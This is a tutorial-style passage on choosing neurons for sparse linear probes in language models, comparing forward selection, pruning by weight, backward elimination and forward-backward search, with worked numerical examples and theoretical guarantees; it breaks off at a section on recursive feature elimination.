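# Greedy forward selection and iterative pruning of probe inputs

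## Choosing a few neurons for a probe, by adding or by pruning

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal signals to predict some labelled property of the input. At each layer, a language model such as BERT turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a text is in French, then the layer holds that information in an easily accessible form. A sparse probe uses only a few neurons, so a good one also narrows down where in the layer the information is.

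A common way to find those few neurons is to fit the probe repeatedly. Greedy forward selection starts with no neurons and keeps adding the most helpful one, while iterative pruning starts with the whole layer and cuts it down, refitting the probe after each cut. The two methods need quite different amounts of computation, and they can select different neurons for the same feature.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" only for the values that come straight out of the nonlinear step inside a layer. That step acts on each coordinate separately, which gives single coordinates some reason to be meaningful on their own. Studies of BERT mostly probe the layer's output vector, where that reason doesn't apply, and call its coordinates "neurons" or "dimensions" interchangeably.

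### What a sparse probe is and how to score it

To find neurons that respond to French, Gurnee and colleagues took passages from Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, and averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a passage. Each passage becomes a row of d numbers, one per neuron, labeled 1 if the passage is French and 0 if it is not. Averaging loses some detail, because a neuron that fires only on French nouns and one that fires only on French verbs can have similar averages.

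The usual probe for such data is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

P(French) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the loss, which is the average negative log probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. A neuron with a weight of zero does not affect the prediction. A k-sparse probe has at most k non-zero weights, so a 1-sparse probe for French amounts to a threshold on a single neuron.

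A low loss on the training passages proves little, since a probe with hundreds of weights can fit accidents of the sample. Researchers therefore score the probe on held-out data, meaning passages that played no part in the training. Accuracy is a poor score when the feature is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 held-out passages are French. A probe that always answers "not French" is right 90% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues rely mainly on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really are French) with recall (the share of French passages that the probe flags):

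F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 passages are French and a probe flags 110 passages, 90 of them French, its precision is 90/110, or 0.82, its recall is 90/100, or 0.90, and its F1 is 0.86. A probe that never flags anything has a recall of 0 and an F1 of 0.

It also helps to look at precision and recall separately. High recall with low precision suggests that the chosen neurons respond to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests that they respond to something narrower, such as French nouns.

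### The number of possible sets

A probe that uses k of a layer's d neurons has d! / (k! (d − k)!) possible input sets. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, which gives 294,528 pairs, and fitting a small probe to each pair is tedious but possible. For sets of 50, the number is about 10⁷⁹. If the set can be any size, there are 2⁷⁶⁸ possibilities. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* that this is far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

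Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, define the task as a search for the set of dimensions that gives held-out labels the highest likelihood, and note that this kind of subset selection is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This limit applies to the worst case, so an exact search may well finish for a particular layer and a small k. Gurnee and colleagues run one that proves its answer optimal, but they call it feasible only for smaller values of k, and in other cases people use approximate methods.

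### Filters, wrappers and penalties

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) sorts the shortcuts by how much they use the classifier to choose neurons. A filter chooses them without the classifier. Mean-difference ranking, for instance, compares each neuron's average activation on French passages and on other passages, keeps the k neurons with the widest gap, and fits the probe only once, on those neurons. A wrapper fits the classifier on many candidate sets and keeps the set that scores best. An embedded method selects neurons during training itself. The standard example is a penalised probe, whose loss includes a term proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. As the penalty grows, more weights go to exactly zero, but the researcher sets the size of the penalty rather than k, and may need several attempts to get the number of neurons they want.

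Iterative pruning by weight falls between the wrapper and the penalised probe. Like a wrapper, it refits the classifier repeatedly, but it doesn't compare candidate sets of neurons. After each fit, it ranks the neurons by their weights and drops those with the smallest weights.

Using the weights to choose neurons has some theoretical support. Guyon and Elisseeff note that when the loss is quadratic in the weights, as in least-squares regression, ranking neurons by weight size gives the same order as ranking them by the estimated rise in loss when each is removed. The inputs must be on a common scale, because a neuron whose activations are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. Logistic loss is not quadratic, so the rule is an approximation for the usual probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that selection by performance is more robust, since weights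 also depend on the regularisation and on how strongly the neurons correlate. For example, two near-copies of one neuron can share a weight that either could have alone.

In *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, Kohavi and John (1997) argued that the best set of inputs depends on the classifier that will use it, so the inputs should be chosen using that classifier. Their wrapper method treats the learning algorithm as a black box. It trains the algorithm on a subset of the inputs, estimates accuracy by cross-validation, and repeats this for other subsets. With ID3, a decision-tree learner, forward selection raised average accuracy on eight real datasets from 84.5% to 86.7%. On a DNA dataset, it kept only 11 of 180 inputs and still improved accuracy. With naive Bayes, which treats inputs as independent within each class, average accuracy hardly changed, but the search kept far fewer inputs.

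A search that tries thousands of sets will find some that do well on the scoring data by luck. When Kohavi and John ran the search on 100 examples with random inputs and random labels, the accuracy estimate that guided it was 26% too high. The remedy is a separate test set that the search does not use. Stańczak and colleagues fit probes on one part of their data, choose dimensions on another and report results on a third.

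### The two procedures

Forward selection builds the set from nothing.

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each neuron outside the set, fit a probe on the set plus that neuron, and record the score.
3. Add the neuron whose probe scored best.
4. Go back to step 2 until the set holds k neurons.

The score may be the training loss or, better, the likelihood or accuracy on validation data. Kohavi and John stop as soon as no single addition improves the score. Researchers studying neurons more often continue to a k chosen beforehand, to see how the score changes with k.

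Iterative pruning works downwards.

1. Fit a probe on all d neurons.
2. Rank the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.
3. Keep the top of the ranking and drop the rest.
4. Refit the probe on the neurons that remain.
5. Go back to step 2 until k neurons remain. The last refit is the finished probe.

In step 3, the researcher can drop one neuron or half of them each round, or follow some other schedule. Gurnee and colleagues use a version called adaptive thresholding, which keeps the k_t neurons with the largest weights at step t. Before the first fit, they use a mean-difference filter to remove some of the layer's neurons from consideration.

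Iterative pruning differs from taking the k largest weights of the first probe because it refits the probe after removing neurons. Once a neuron is gone, the refitted probe can rely more on the others, and a neuron that had a small weight in the full-layer probe may move up the ranking.

An older way to prune, which Kohavi and John call backward elimination, fits a probe without each neuron in turn, then removes the neuron whose absence does least harm. This is forward selection in reverse, and a true wrapper. Because it starts from the full set, it can more easily detect inputs that help only in combination. Kohavi and John found the plain form too slow and sped it up by removing inputs in batches. After scoring every single removal, they tried the best two together, then the best three, and so on for as long as the estimate improved. On an artificial problem with seven relevant inputs out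 of ten, this backward search with ID3 found all seven, whereas the forward search had stopped with none. On the eight real datasets, it did slightly worse than the forward search for decision trees (85.4% against 86.6%) and slightly better for naive Bayes (88.7% against 88.3%). These results don't show a general advantage for either direction.

### How many fits each search needs

To choose 50 of BERT's 768 neurons, forward selection fits 768 probes for the first neuron, 767 for the second, and so on down to 719 for the fiftieth, a total of 37,175. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues give the round figure of 38,400, which is 50 times 768. Stańczak and colleagues give 37,893, which is the total for 51 steps.

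Backward elimination from 768 neurons to 50 tests 768 removals in the first round, 767 in the second, and so on down to 51 in the last, for a total of 294,021 fits. Pruning by weight needs only one fit per round. Dropping one neuron at a time takes 719 fits, one at every size from 768 down to 50. Halving the number of neurons each round takes about five, at 768, 384, 192, 96 and 50 neurons.

| Search from 768 neurons to 50 | Fits | Neurons in each fit | Neurons summed over all fits |
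|---|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | 37,175 | 1 to 50 | 937,550 |
| Pruning, testing every removal | 294,021 | 767 down to 50 | about 151 million |
| Pruning, smallest weight one at a time | 719 | 768 down to 50 | 294,071 |
| Pruning by halving | 5 | 768 down to 50 | 1,490 |

Counting fits understates the time pruning takes, because a probe on 700 neurons takes longer to fit than a probe on 7. Kohavi and John give this as their main reason for starting most of their searches from the empty set. The last column roughly accounts for this difference. If the time for a fit is proportional to the number of neurons in it, forward selection takes about three times as long as pruning one weight at a time, although it needs about fifty times as many fits. With some solvers, the time grows faster than that. When there are many more examples than neurons, the time per step of Newton's method grows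 with the square of the number of neurons, and by that measure one-at-a-time pruning takes nearly five times as long as forward selection. Halving is by far the fastest under either assumption.

Forward selection is easier to run in parallel than weight-based pruning. The 768 fits in its first round are independent, so they can run at the same time on as many processors as are available. In weight-based pruning, each fit must finish before the next neurons to drop can be chosen.

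These searches can still be slow. Kohavi and John's searches took up to 15 hours of processor time on a 1990s workstation for the DNA data, which has only 180 inputs. Stańczak and colleagues retrained a linear probe for every set that a greedy search considered, and needed several hours on a modern graphics card for one grammatical property of English.

Larger models require more fits. Pythia-6.9B, EleutherAI's open language model, has 16,384 neurons of the kind that Gurnee and colleagues probe in each layer, and about 524,000 in all. Choosing just 8 neurons from one layer takes 131,044 fits by forward selection and 12 by repeated halving. Gurnee and colleagues probed every layer for more than 100 features. Forward selection at that scale would take over 400 million fits for this one model, each on at most 8 neurons. Removing neurons one at a time, and testing every possible removal at each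 step, would take about 134 million fits for a single layer and a single feature, most of them on thousands of neurons.

### Nested sets

Both procedures produce nested sets of neurons, as Guyon and Elisseeff observe. The set of 5 contains the set of 4, which contains the set of 3, because forward selection never removes a neuron it has added and pruning never restores one it has dropped.

Nesting is convenient because a single run of forward selection up to 50 neurons also selects a set for every smaller size, so a researcher can plot F1 against k without starting again. The run also orders the neurons, and each step along the curve comes from adding one known neuron. Exact search has neither advantage, since it must solve a new problem for each k and may select quite different neurons each time.

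The best sets need not be nested, however. For example, a layer might have a neuron A that detects French fairly well but makes some mistakes, a neuron B that fires on every Romance language, and a neuron C that fires on every Romance language except French. B and C are each worse than A on their own, but together they detect French perfectly, because subtracting C from B leaves exactly the French passages. The best single neuron is therefore A, while the best pair is B and C. No nested sequence can contain both sets, so any method that adds or removes neurons one at a time and never reverses a choice must miss the best set at one of the two sizes.

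This problem can arise without such a contrived layer. Kohavi and John cite a result by Cover and Campenhout that holds even when the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, a very well-behaved case. For a class of scoring measures, no procedure that picks one input at a time is guaranteed to find the best set of a given size. Adding the best pair and then removing the worst single input can fail too.

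Sometimes there is no single best set. If two neurons are perfectly correlated, either can replace the other with no loss of accuracy, so two searches may return different sets that are equally good. Kohavi and John call an input strongly relevant if removing it alone would harm an ideal classifier, and weakly relevant if removing it alone would do no harm but adding it to some smaller set of inputs would help. Two copies of a French neuron are each only weakly relevant, so a search for the smallest good set will tend to leave one out. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of sparse probing, because a neuron's absence from the chosen set is poor evidence that it is unrelated to the feature.

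## Small worked examples in which the search path changes the chosen neurons

Forward selection and iterative pruning can choose different neurons even in a layer of three. With so few neurons, we can compute every probe's score by hand and see where the two searches diverge.

The arithmetic is simplest when the quantity to predict, y, is a number rather than a class. The probe is then a linear regression, which predicts y from a weighted sum of activations. Its score is the explained variance, written R², which is the share of the variance of y that the prediction accounts for. A probe that always guesses the average of y scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. For a probe on a single neuron x,

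R² = cov(x, y)² / (var(x) × var(y))

where var is the variance and cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together.

### Example A: two exact neurons and a noisy sum

Suppose that the activations of two neurons, x₁ and x₂, vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and that y is their sum. A third neuron, x₃, already carries the sum, but with some noise:

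y = x₁ + x₂

x₃ = x₁ + x₂ + noise

The noise is independent of x₁ and x₂ and also has a variance of 1. Independent variances add, so y has a variance of 2 and x₃ has a variance of 3. The covariance of x₃ with y is 2, because they share both x₁ and x₂, while the covariance of x₁ with y is 1. This gives the single-neuron scores:

R²(x₃) = 2² / (3 × 2) = 0.667

R²(x₁) = R²(x₂) = 1² / (1 × 2) = 0.5

A probe with both x₃ and x₁ does better. It has x₁ exactly, so it only has to estimate x₂, and x₃ minus x₁ equals x₂ plus the noise. Since x₂ and the noise have equal variances, the best estimate of x₂ is half of that difference. The remaining error has variance 0.5, a quarter of the variance of y, so R² is 0.75. The pair x₃ and x₂ scores the same by symmetry. A probe with x₁ and x₂ predicts y exactly.

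| Neurons in the probe | R² | Forward selection | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | 0.5 | | its choice for k = 1 |
| x₃ alone | 0.667 | its choice for k = 1 | |
| x₃ with x₁, or x₃ with x₂ | 0.75 | its choice for k = 2 | |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | | its choice for k = 2 |
| all three | 1 | its choice for k = 3 | starting point |

Forward selection takes x₃ first, because x₃ alone scores 0.667, while x₁ and x₂ each score 0.5. It can then add x₁ or x₂, and either brings the score to 0.75. Pruning starts with an exact fit on all three neurons, with weights of 1 on x₁, 1 on x₂ and 0 on x₃. It therefore drops x₃ and still has a perfect score at k = 2, compared with 0.75 for forward selection. To get down to one neuron, it must drop x₁ or x₂, which leaves a score of 0.5, compared with 0.667 for forward selection.

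A yes-or-no label gives the same result. Suppose that x₁, x₂ and the noise follow normal distributions and that the label is "yes" whenever x₁ + x₂ is positive. A regression prediction with a given R² has the right sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π. The accuracy is therefore 75% for x₁ alone, 80% for x₃ alone, 83% for x₃ with x₁, and 100% for x₁ with x₂. Forward selection guided by accuracy would again start with x₃ and reach only 83% with two neurons.

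*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, by Guyon and Elisseeff, uses a drawing of a similar classification problem to weigh a common argument for pruning, that forward selection judges each input without the inputs that are added later. In this example, pruning does find the better pair of inputs. But Guyon and Elisseeff add that if a researcher needs only one input, pruning will already have thrown away the best one.

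### Path dependence

The two searches select different neurons because the gain in R² from adding a neuron depends on which neurons the probe already has. Adding x₂ raises R² by 0.5 when the probe is empty, by 0.083 when it holds x₃, and by 0.25 when it holds x₃ and x₁. Adding x₃ raises R² by 0.667 when the probe is empty, but not at all when it holds x₁ and x₂.

A greedy search measures each neuron's value once, relative to the neurons in the set at that moment. Its final set is therefore path dependent, meaning that it depends on the order of earlier additions or removals. Forward selection correctly adds x₃ first, since x₃ is the best single neuron, but it can't remove x₃ at k = 2, when x₃ no longer belongs in the best pair. Pruning correctly drops x₃ on the way to two neurons, but it can't bring x₃ back for k = 1. Running both searches and keeping the better probe at each size would solve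 this example, but not every layer.

Example A also contains two ties between x₁ and x₂, one over which neuron forward selection adds second and one over which neuron pruning keeps last. In a real sample, their correlations with y are never exactly equal, so chance decides both. More data doesn't help, because it shrinks the difference between the correlations without favouring either neuron. Two researchers with different samples could both prune to one neuron, get R² of about 0.5, and report neurons that are unrelated to each other.

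To make such choices more stable, Guyon and Elisseeff describe repeating the selection on many random subsamples of the data and counting how often each input appears. In example A, forward selection to k = 2 would pick x₃ in every subsample and each of x₁ and x₂ in about half of them. The counts would reveal the tie between x₁ and x₂ but still rank x₃ first, even though the best pair doesn't include it. Repetition helps with chance variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the forward search makes in every subsample.

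### How far forward selection can fall short

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, proved a lower limit on the score that forward selection reaches in linear regression. The limit depends on how far the data depart from diminishing returns. A score has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if adding a neuron to a set never helps more than adding it to one of that set's subsets. Nemhauser and colleagues had earlier proved that when a submodular score never falls as the set grows, greedy selection of k items reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for k items.

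Explained variance isn't always submodular. In example A, x₂ adds 0.083 to the set {x₃} but 0.25 to the larger set {x₃, x₁}. Das and Kempe measure the departure with the submodularity ratio, γ. Take a starting set L and a group S of other neurons. Add up what each member of S would contribute to L on its own, and divide by what the whole group contributes together:

ratio = [sum over x in S of (R²(L with x) − R²(L))] / [R²(L with all of S) − R²(L)]

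The submodularity ratio is the smallest value of this fraction over all subsets L of the set that forward selection chose, including the empty set, and all groups S of at most k neurons outside L. It is at least 1 if the score is submodular. A value near 0 means that adding some group to some L raises the score far more than the sum of the gains from adding each member alone.

In example A with k = 2, forward selection chose x₃ and x₁. Starting from the empty set, the group {x₁, x₂} gives a ratio of (0.5 + 0.5) / 1 = 1, and the groups that include x₃ give more than 1. Starting from {x₃}, x₁ and x₂ contribute 0.083 each but 0.333 together, so the ratio is 0.167 / 0.333 = 0.5. No other choice of L and S gives a lower ratio, so γ = 0.5.

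Das and Kempe prove that

R²(forward selection) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) × R²(best set of k)

With γ = 0.5, the factor is 0.39. The best pair scores 1, so the theorem guarantees that forward selection scores at least 0.39. It reaches 0.75.

The proof tracks the gap between the current score and the best score for k neurons. At any step, adding all the missing members of the best set would close the gap. By the definition of γ, their separate contributions add up to at least γ times the gap. There are at most k of them, so at least one contributes γ/k of the gap or more, and forward selection takes a neuron at least that good. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the best score, and this fraction is never more than e^(−γ). In example A, γ/k is 0.25, so each step must close at least a quarter of the remaining gap. The first step closes 0.667 of the gap, and the second closes 0.083 of the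 remaining 0.333, which is exactly a quarter. Using (1 − γ/k)^k instead of e^(−γ) raises the guarantee a little, to 0.44.

γ is hard to compute for a real layer because its definition covers every group S. Das and Kempe show that γ is never smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of the neurons' correlation matrix, which approaches 0 as some neuron gets closer to being an exact weighted sum of others. In example A, that eigenvalue is 0.18, and using it in place of γ lowers the guarantee from 0.39 to 0.17. On two real datasets and a synthetic one, Das and Kempe found smallest eigenvalues near 0 but much larger submodularity ratios. They think this partly explains why greedy selection often does well on strongly correlated inputs.

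The theorem bounds only the loss in explained variance on the data used for the search. It does not guarantee that the search finds the right neurons. In example A, forward selection gets three quarters of the best score even though half the neurons it chooses are wrong.

Most probes predict a class with logistic regression, which Das and Kempe's proof doesn't cover. In *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016) extend the guarantee to any model whose log-likelihood has curvature within fixed limits, with logistic regression as one of their cases. In place of R², they use the gain in log-likelihood over a model with all weights at zero. If m is the smallest curvature and M the largest over weight vectors with at most 2k non-zero entries, then γ is at least m/M, so forward selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−m/M) of the best gain.

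Suppose half the labels are "yes", so the empty probe has an average loss of 0.69, and the best probe with k neurons has a loss of 0.10. The best gain is then 0.59. If γ is 0.5, forward selection is guaranteed to gain at least 0.23, for a loss of at most 0.46. This guarantee is weak when the best probe reaches 0.10, and it does not translate directly into an F1 score.

The guarantee may be even weaker for features that a probe detects almost perfectly. Each example contributes to the curvature of the logistic loss in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "yes". This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. When large weights push most predictions close to 0 or 1, m becomes tiny compared with M and the guarantee approaches zero. A penalty on large weights adds curvature, which limits this effect.

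Elenberg and colleagues offer two ways to trade computation against the guarantee. The first is to let forward selection choose more than k neurons. If it picks 3k and γ is still 0.5 for the larger set, it reaches at least 78% of the score of the best k neurons. The second is to avoid fitting a probe for every candidate. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a method from signal processing, adds the neuron that correlates most strongly with the current probe's errors and then refits once, so choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons takes 50 fits instead of 37,175. Elenberg and colleagues prove a factor of 1 − e^(−m/M) for this method, while forward selection's factor of 1 − e^(−γ) can be higher. In example A, the two methods make the same choices.

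### Why no order of search is always safe

A sequential search that considers pairs of inputs or goes back one step can still fall into such traps. Kohavi and John support this point with a theorem from Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*. The theorem covers every ranking of the input subsets by error rate in which adding an input never makes the error worse. For any such ranking, there is a problem with two normally distributed classes that produces it exactly.

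In a layer of ten neurons, the two that do worst alone can form the best pair. In another such layer, the best set of five shares no neuron with the best set of four. Cover and Van Campenhout conclude that no known sequential procedure short of exhaustive search is optimal.

The two classes in the theorem have opposite means and the same covariances. The best possible classifier for such data is a weighted sum with a threshold, which is what a linear probe computes. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of possible neuron sets, not from the probe being too simple for the data.

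Their rule, that removing neurons never lowers the error, still lets an exact search skip some sets. If a set of 20 neurons has a higher error than a set of 5 already found, no subset of the 20 can beat that set of 5, so the search can skip them all. Branch-and-bound methods rely on this, and how much they can skip depends on the data. The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not that they occur in trained networks.

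### When pruning finds the best set

Pruning has a stronger guarantee than forward selection, but under narrower conditions. Couvreur and Bresler proved in *On the optimality of the backward greedy algorithm* (2000) that backward elimination for least-squares regression finds the best set of k inputs if two conditions hold:

- The input matrix has full column rank. For a probe, this means that no neuron's activations are an exact weighted sum of the other neurons' activations.
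- The best k inputs predict y closely enough. The error that remains must be smaller than a threshold that depends on the data.

Couvreur and Bresler suspected that computing their threshold is itself NP-hard, so a researcher could rarely check the second condition. Ament and Gomes (2021), in *On the Optimality of Backward Regression*, replaced it with a stricter threshold that is easy to compute:

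size of the error < (σ_min / 2) × smallest weight in the best probe

Here the weight is taken in absolute value, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of the activation matrix. Like the smallest eigenvalue in Das and Kempe's work, σ_min is 0 when one neuron is an exact linear combination of others. Ament and Gomes show that the same threshold gives a guarantee for pruning by absolute weight.

Example A meets the condition for k = 2 and fails it for k = 1. After scaling by the number of examples, σ_min is 0.52. The best pair has weights of 1 and 1, so the threshold is 0.26, and the error is 0. Pruning would still find x₁ and x₂ if y contained noise of its own with a standard deviation of up to 0.26. For k = 1, the best probe uses x₃ with a weight of 0.667. The error has a standard deviation of 0.82, above the threshold of 0.17, so the guarantee does not apply, and pruning chooses the wrong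 input.

A researcher can apply this test after pruning. If the finished probe's error is below the threshold, no other set of the same size does better. Otherwise, the set may still be the best, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Probes that predict a language feature from a handful of neurons will rarely have an error that small.

By comparison, the usual guarantee that forward selection will recover the right inputs requires every neuron's absolute correlations with any k others to sum to less than one half. In example A, x₃ has a correlation of 0.58 with each of x₁ and x₂, and these two alone sum to 1.15. Ament and Gomes tested forward selection and pruning on random problems with 64 inputs, 32 of them relevant. Pruning recovered the right inputs on strongly correlated data where forward selection failed, and the noise it could tolerate grew roughly in proportion to σ_min, as their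 theorem predicts. In further experiments, forward selection's explained variance declined much more gradually than its ability to recover the right inputs. Similarly, forward selection scores 75% in example A despite choosing the wrong neurons.

Simulations in *Optimal Solutions for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2007) also support Couvreur and Bresler's result. When noise was low, backward elimination found the correct inputs even where the lasso, the regression version of the penalised probe, did not.

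The rank condition is hard to meet for large layers. The activation matrix can have full column rank only if there are at least as many examples as neurons, so a layer with 16,384 neurons needs at least 16,384 labelled passages. With fewer, the probe on the full layer can usually fit the training data perfectly, and it still fits perfectly after any one neuron is removed. Zhang points out in *Adaptive Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithm for Sparse Learning with Linear Models* that backward elimination then cannot distinguish relevant inputs from irrelevant ones.

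Filtering out most neurons before the first fit avoids the problem, but it can discard useful ones. Guyon and Elisseeff construct an example in which one input gives no separation between two classes by itself but improves the separation when combined with another input. A filter that scores each neuron alone would discard that input before pruning began.

Forward selection can do the narrowing instead. *Sparse Bayesian Learning via Stepwise Regression* (Ament and Gomes, 2021), a longer treatment of the backward algorithm, shows that if a forward search ends with any set that contains all the right inputs, backward elimination can remove the extras, again provided that the noise is small enough. In example A, a forward search that continues to three neurons includes both x₁ and x₂, and one backward removal then leaves the perfect pair.

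### Forward selection with removals

Zhang's own algorithm, FoBa (for forward-backward), mixes the two directions throughout the search. It works as follows.

1. Add the neuron that reduces the loss most, refit the probe, and record how much the loss fell.
2. If the fall is below a small threshold, undo the addition and stop.
3. Find the neuron in the set whose removal would raise the loss least. If the rise is no more than half of the fall recorded when the set last grew to its present size, remove that neuron and refit.
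4. Repeat step 3 until no neuron qualifies, then go back to step 1.

Under the rule of one half, removals can never undo more than half of what the additions gained, so every addition leaves a lasting improvement and the search must end. Zhang contrasts this with a common rule in statistical software, which drops any input whose removal worsens the fit by less than a fixed amount. If that amount is too small, wrongly chosen inputs stay in the set, and if it is too large, the rule removes good inputs too.

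Example A has the same structure as Zhang's own illustration, in which the target is a combination of two inputs but lies closer to a third. FoBa first adds x₃, which raises explained variance by 0.667, and then x₁ (or x₂), which raises it by 0.083. After each addition, any removal would lose more than half of that addition's gain, so FoBa removes nothing. It then adds the remaining input, for a gain of 0.25. The refitted probe gives x₃ a weight of 0, so FoBa can remove x₃ without losing any explained variance. This leaves x₁ and x₂, which together explain all the variance. Removing either would lower explained variance by 0.5, and adding x₃ back would gain nothing, so the search ends.

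The search goes through {x₃}, then {x₃, x₁}, then all three neurons, and finally {x₁, x₂}. Keeping the best set seen at each size gives {x₃} for k = 1 and {x₁, x₂} for k = 2, and both are correct. A search that produces nested sets could not return both, because {x₁, x₂} does not contain x₃.

The repair works only if the search can grow past the target size. A researcher who wanted two neurons and stopped at the second addition would get the same 0.75 as with plain forward selection. A stopping threshold can also end the search too early. The second addition gains only 0.083, so a threshold of 0.1 would leave x₃ alone and miss the gain of 0.25 from the third addition. In his experiments, Zhang avoids setting a threshold by running the search for five times as many steps as the largest size he wants, then picking the best set at each size.

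Zhang tested FoBa on 50 simulated datasets, each with 100 examples and 500 moderately correlated inputs, of which 5 were relevant. When each method had to choose five inputs, FoBa got 0.76 of them wrong on average, forward selection 1.8, and the lasso 3.2. Plain pruning was not an option because there were five times as many inputs as examples. On a dataset of Boston house prices, FoBa had a lower training error than forward selection at every set size. It also had the lowest test error for the smallest sets, but its test error rose faster than forward selection's as the sets grew. Zhang attributes this to overfitting, since FoBa explores more sets. Exploring fewer sets can therefore help forward selection when data are scarce.

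Ament and Gomes propose a related method that keeps the set at size k. It starts with the k inputs that correlate most strongly with y, then repeatedly adds the best input outside the set and removes the least useful one in it. In example A with k = 2, it starts with x₃ and either x₁ or x₂, and needs only one exchange, which adds the missing neuron and drops x₃.

### Example B: four copies of one neuron

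Example A compares forward selection with pruning. Two pruning schedules can also keep different neurons when a layer contains duplicate neurons.

Suppose that neurons c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ are identical, so that c can stand for the activation of any of them. A fifth neuron, b, is independent of c, both have a variance of 1, and the target is

y = c + 0.4b

The variance of y is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16. A probe on any one copy of c explains 1 / 1.16 ≈ 0.86 of this variance, and a probe on b explains 0.16 / 1.16 ≈ 0.14. The best single neuron is therefore a copy of c, and the best pair is one copy and b, which predicts y exactly.

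In the full-layer probe, only the sum of the four copies' weights affects the prediction, so least squares alone doesn't determine how to divide it. A ridge penalty does, because it adds a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and this sum is smallest when the copies share the weight equally. Four weights of 0.25 have squares that add up to 0.25, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1. With a small penalty, each copy therefore gets a weight of about 0.25, and b gets about 0.4.

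Cutting from five neurons to one in a single step keeps b, which has the largest weight but matters least, and the refitted probe explains 0.14 of the variance. Three copies would have been enough to cause this mistake, since each would have had a weight of 0.33, still below b's. Guyon and Elisseeff warn that a highly relevant input can rank low because it is redundant, as the copies do here.

Refitting the probe after each cut corrects the ranking. When neurons are pruned one at a time, the first cut drops one copy, and the weights of the other three rise to 0.33 each. The second cut drops another copy and leaves two with weights of 0.5, so b, still at 0.4, now has the smallest weight. The third cut drops b, and the fourth drops one of the two remaining copies, leaving a probe that explains 0.86.

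But this gradual search chooses the wrong pair at k = 2, where it keeps two copies of the same neuron, which explain no more than one copy would. A single cut from five neurons to two keeps b and one copy, which gives a perfect score.

| Search | Neurons and R² at k = 2 | Neuron and R² at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut by weight from five neurons | b and a copy, 1 | b, 0.14 |
| Smallest weight, one at a time | two copies, 0.86 | a copy, 0.86 |
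| By weight, from five to two to one | b and a copy, 1 | a copy, 0.86 |
| Backward elimination, testing every removal | b and a copy, 1 | a copy, 0.86 |
| Forward selection | a copy and b, 1 | a copy, 0.86 |
| Ranking each neuron by its own R² | two copies, 0.86 | a copy, 0.86 |

The schedule from five to two to one succeeds because it happens to make its first cut while the copies still share their weight and its second after they stop. With other weights and numbers of copies, a different schedule would succeed. Forward selection works here because returns diminish. Once one copy is in the set, the others add nothing, and b is the only neuron left worth adding. Exact copies reduce the smallest eigenvalue to 0, so the eigenvalue version of Das and Kempe's guarantee gives no useful bound, but the submodularity ratio is 1.

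Testing every removal succeeds because it measures how much the probe's error rises after the remaining weights are refit. Weight size instead reflects how much the error rises if the other weights stay fixed. In that case, dropping a copy raises the error variance by 0.25², or about 0.06, and dropping b raises it by 0.16. After a refit, dropping a copy raises it by almost nothing, because the weights on the other three copies grow to compensate, while dropping b still raises it by 0.16.

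In least-squares regression, there is a way to get the true cost without a separate refit for every neuron. Ament and Gomes use an exact formula for it, which can take this form:

rise in error variance = weight² × variance of the neuron × (1 − R² of the neuron)

The last R² is the share of the neuron's variance that the other neurons in the probe can predict. For an exact copy it is 1, so removing the neuron does not worsen the fit (apart from the small effect of the ridge penalty). In Ament and Gomes's timings, backward elimination with this formula was slower than pruning by weight by only a small constant factor. For a linear regression on BERT's 768 dimensions, the formula would reduce backward elimination from 294,021 fits to 719, the same number as weight pruning.

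Statisticians often get the same ranking from the Wald T statistic, which is a weight divided by its standard error. *Best Subset Selection* (2025) describes it as a common criterion for elimination. Neurons that nearly copy each other have large standard errors, because the data barely determine how to split the weight between them, so their T statistics are small even when their joint contribution is large. For a logistic probe, the T statistic only approximates how much removing a neuron raises the loss, but unlike a ranking by weight, it accounts for overlap between neurons.

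## Recursive feature elimination in cancer gene selection

Iterative pruning with refits took its standard form in cancer research. By the late 1990s, DNA microarrays could measure the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample, but a typical study had only a few dozen samples. In *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) looked for a small set of genes that could distinguish one kind of tissue from another, both to make diagnostic tests cheaper and to find genes worth studying. Their procedure, which they called recursive feature elimination (RFE), is the pruning loop described earlier, with genes replacing neurons, patients replacing passages, and a support vector machine replacing logistic regression.

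### The algorithm and the squared-weight score

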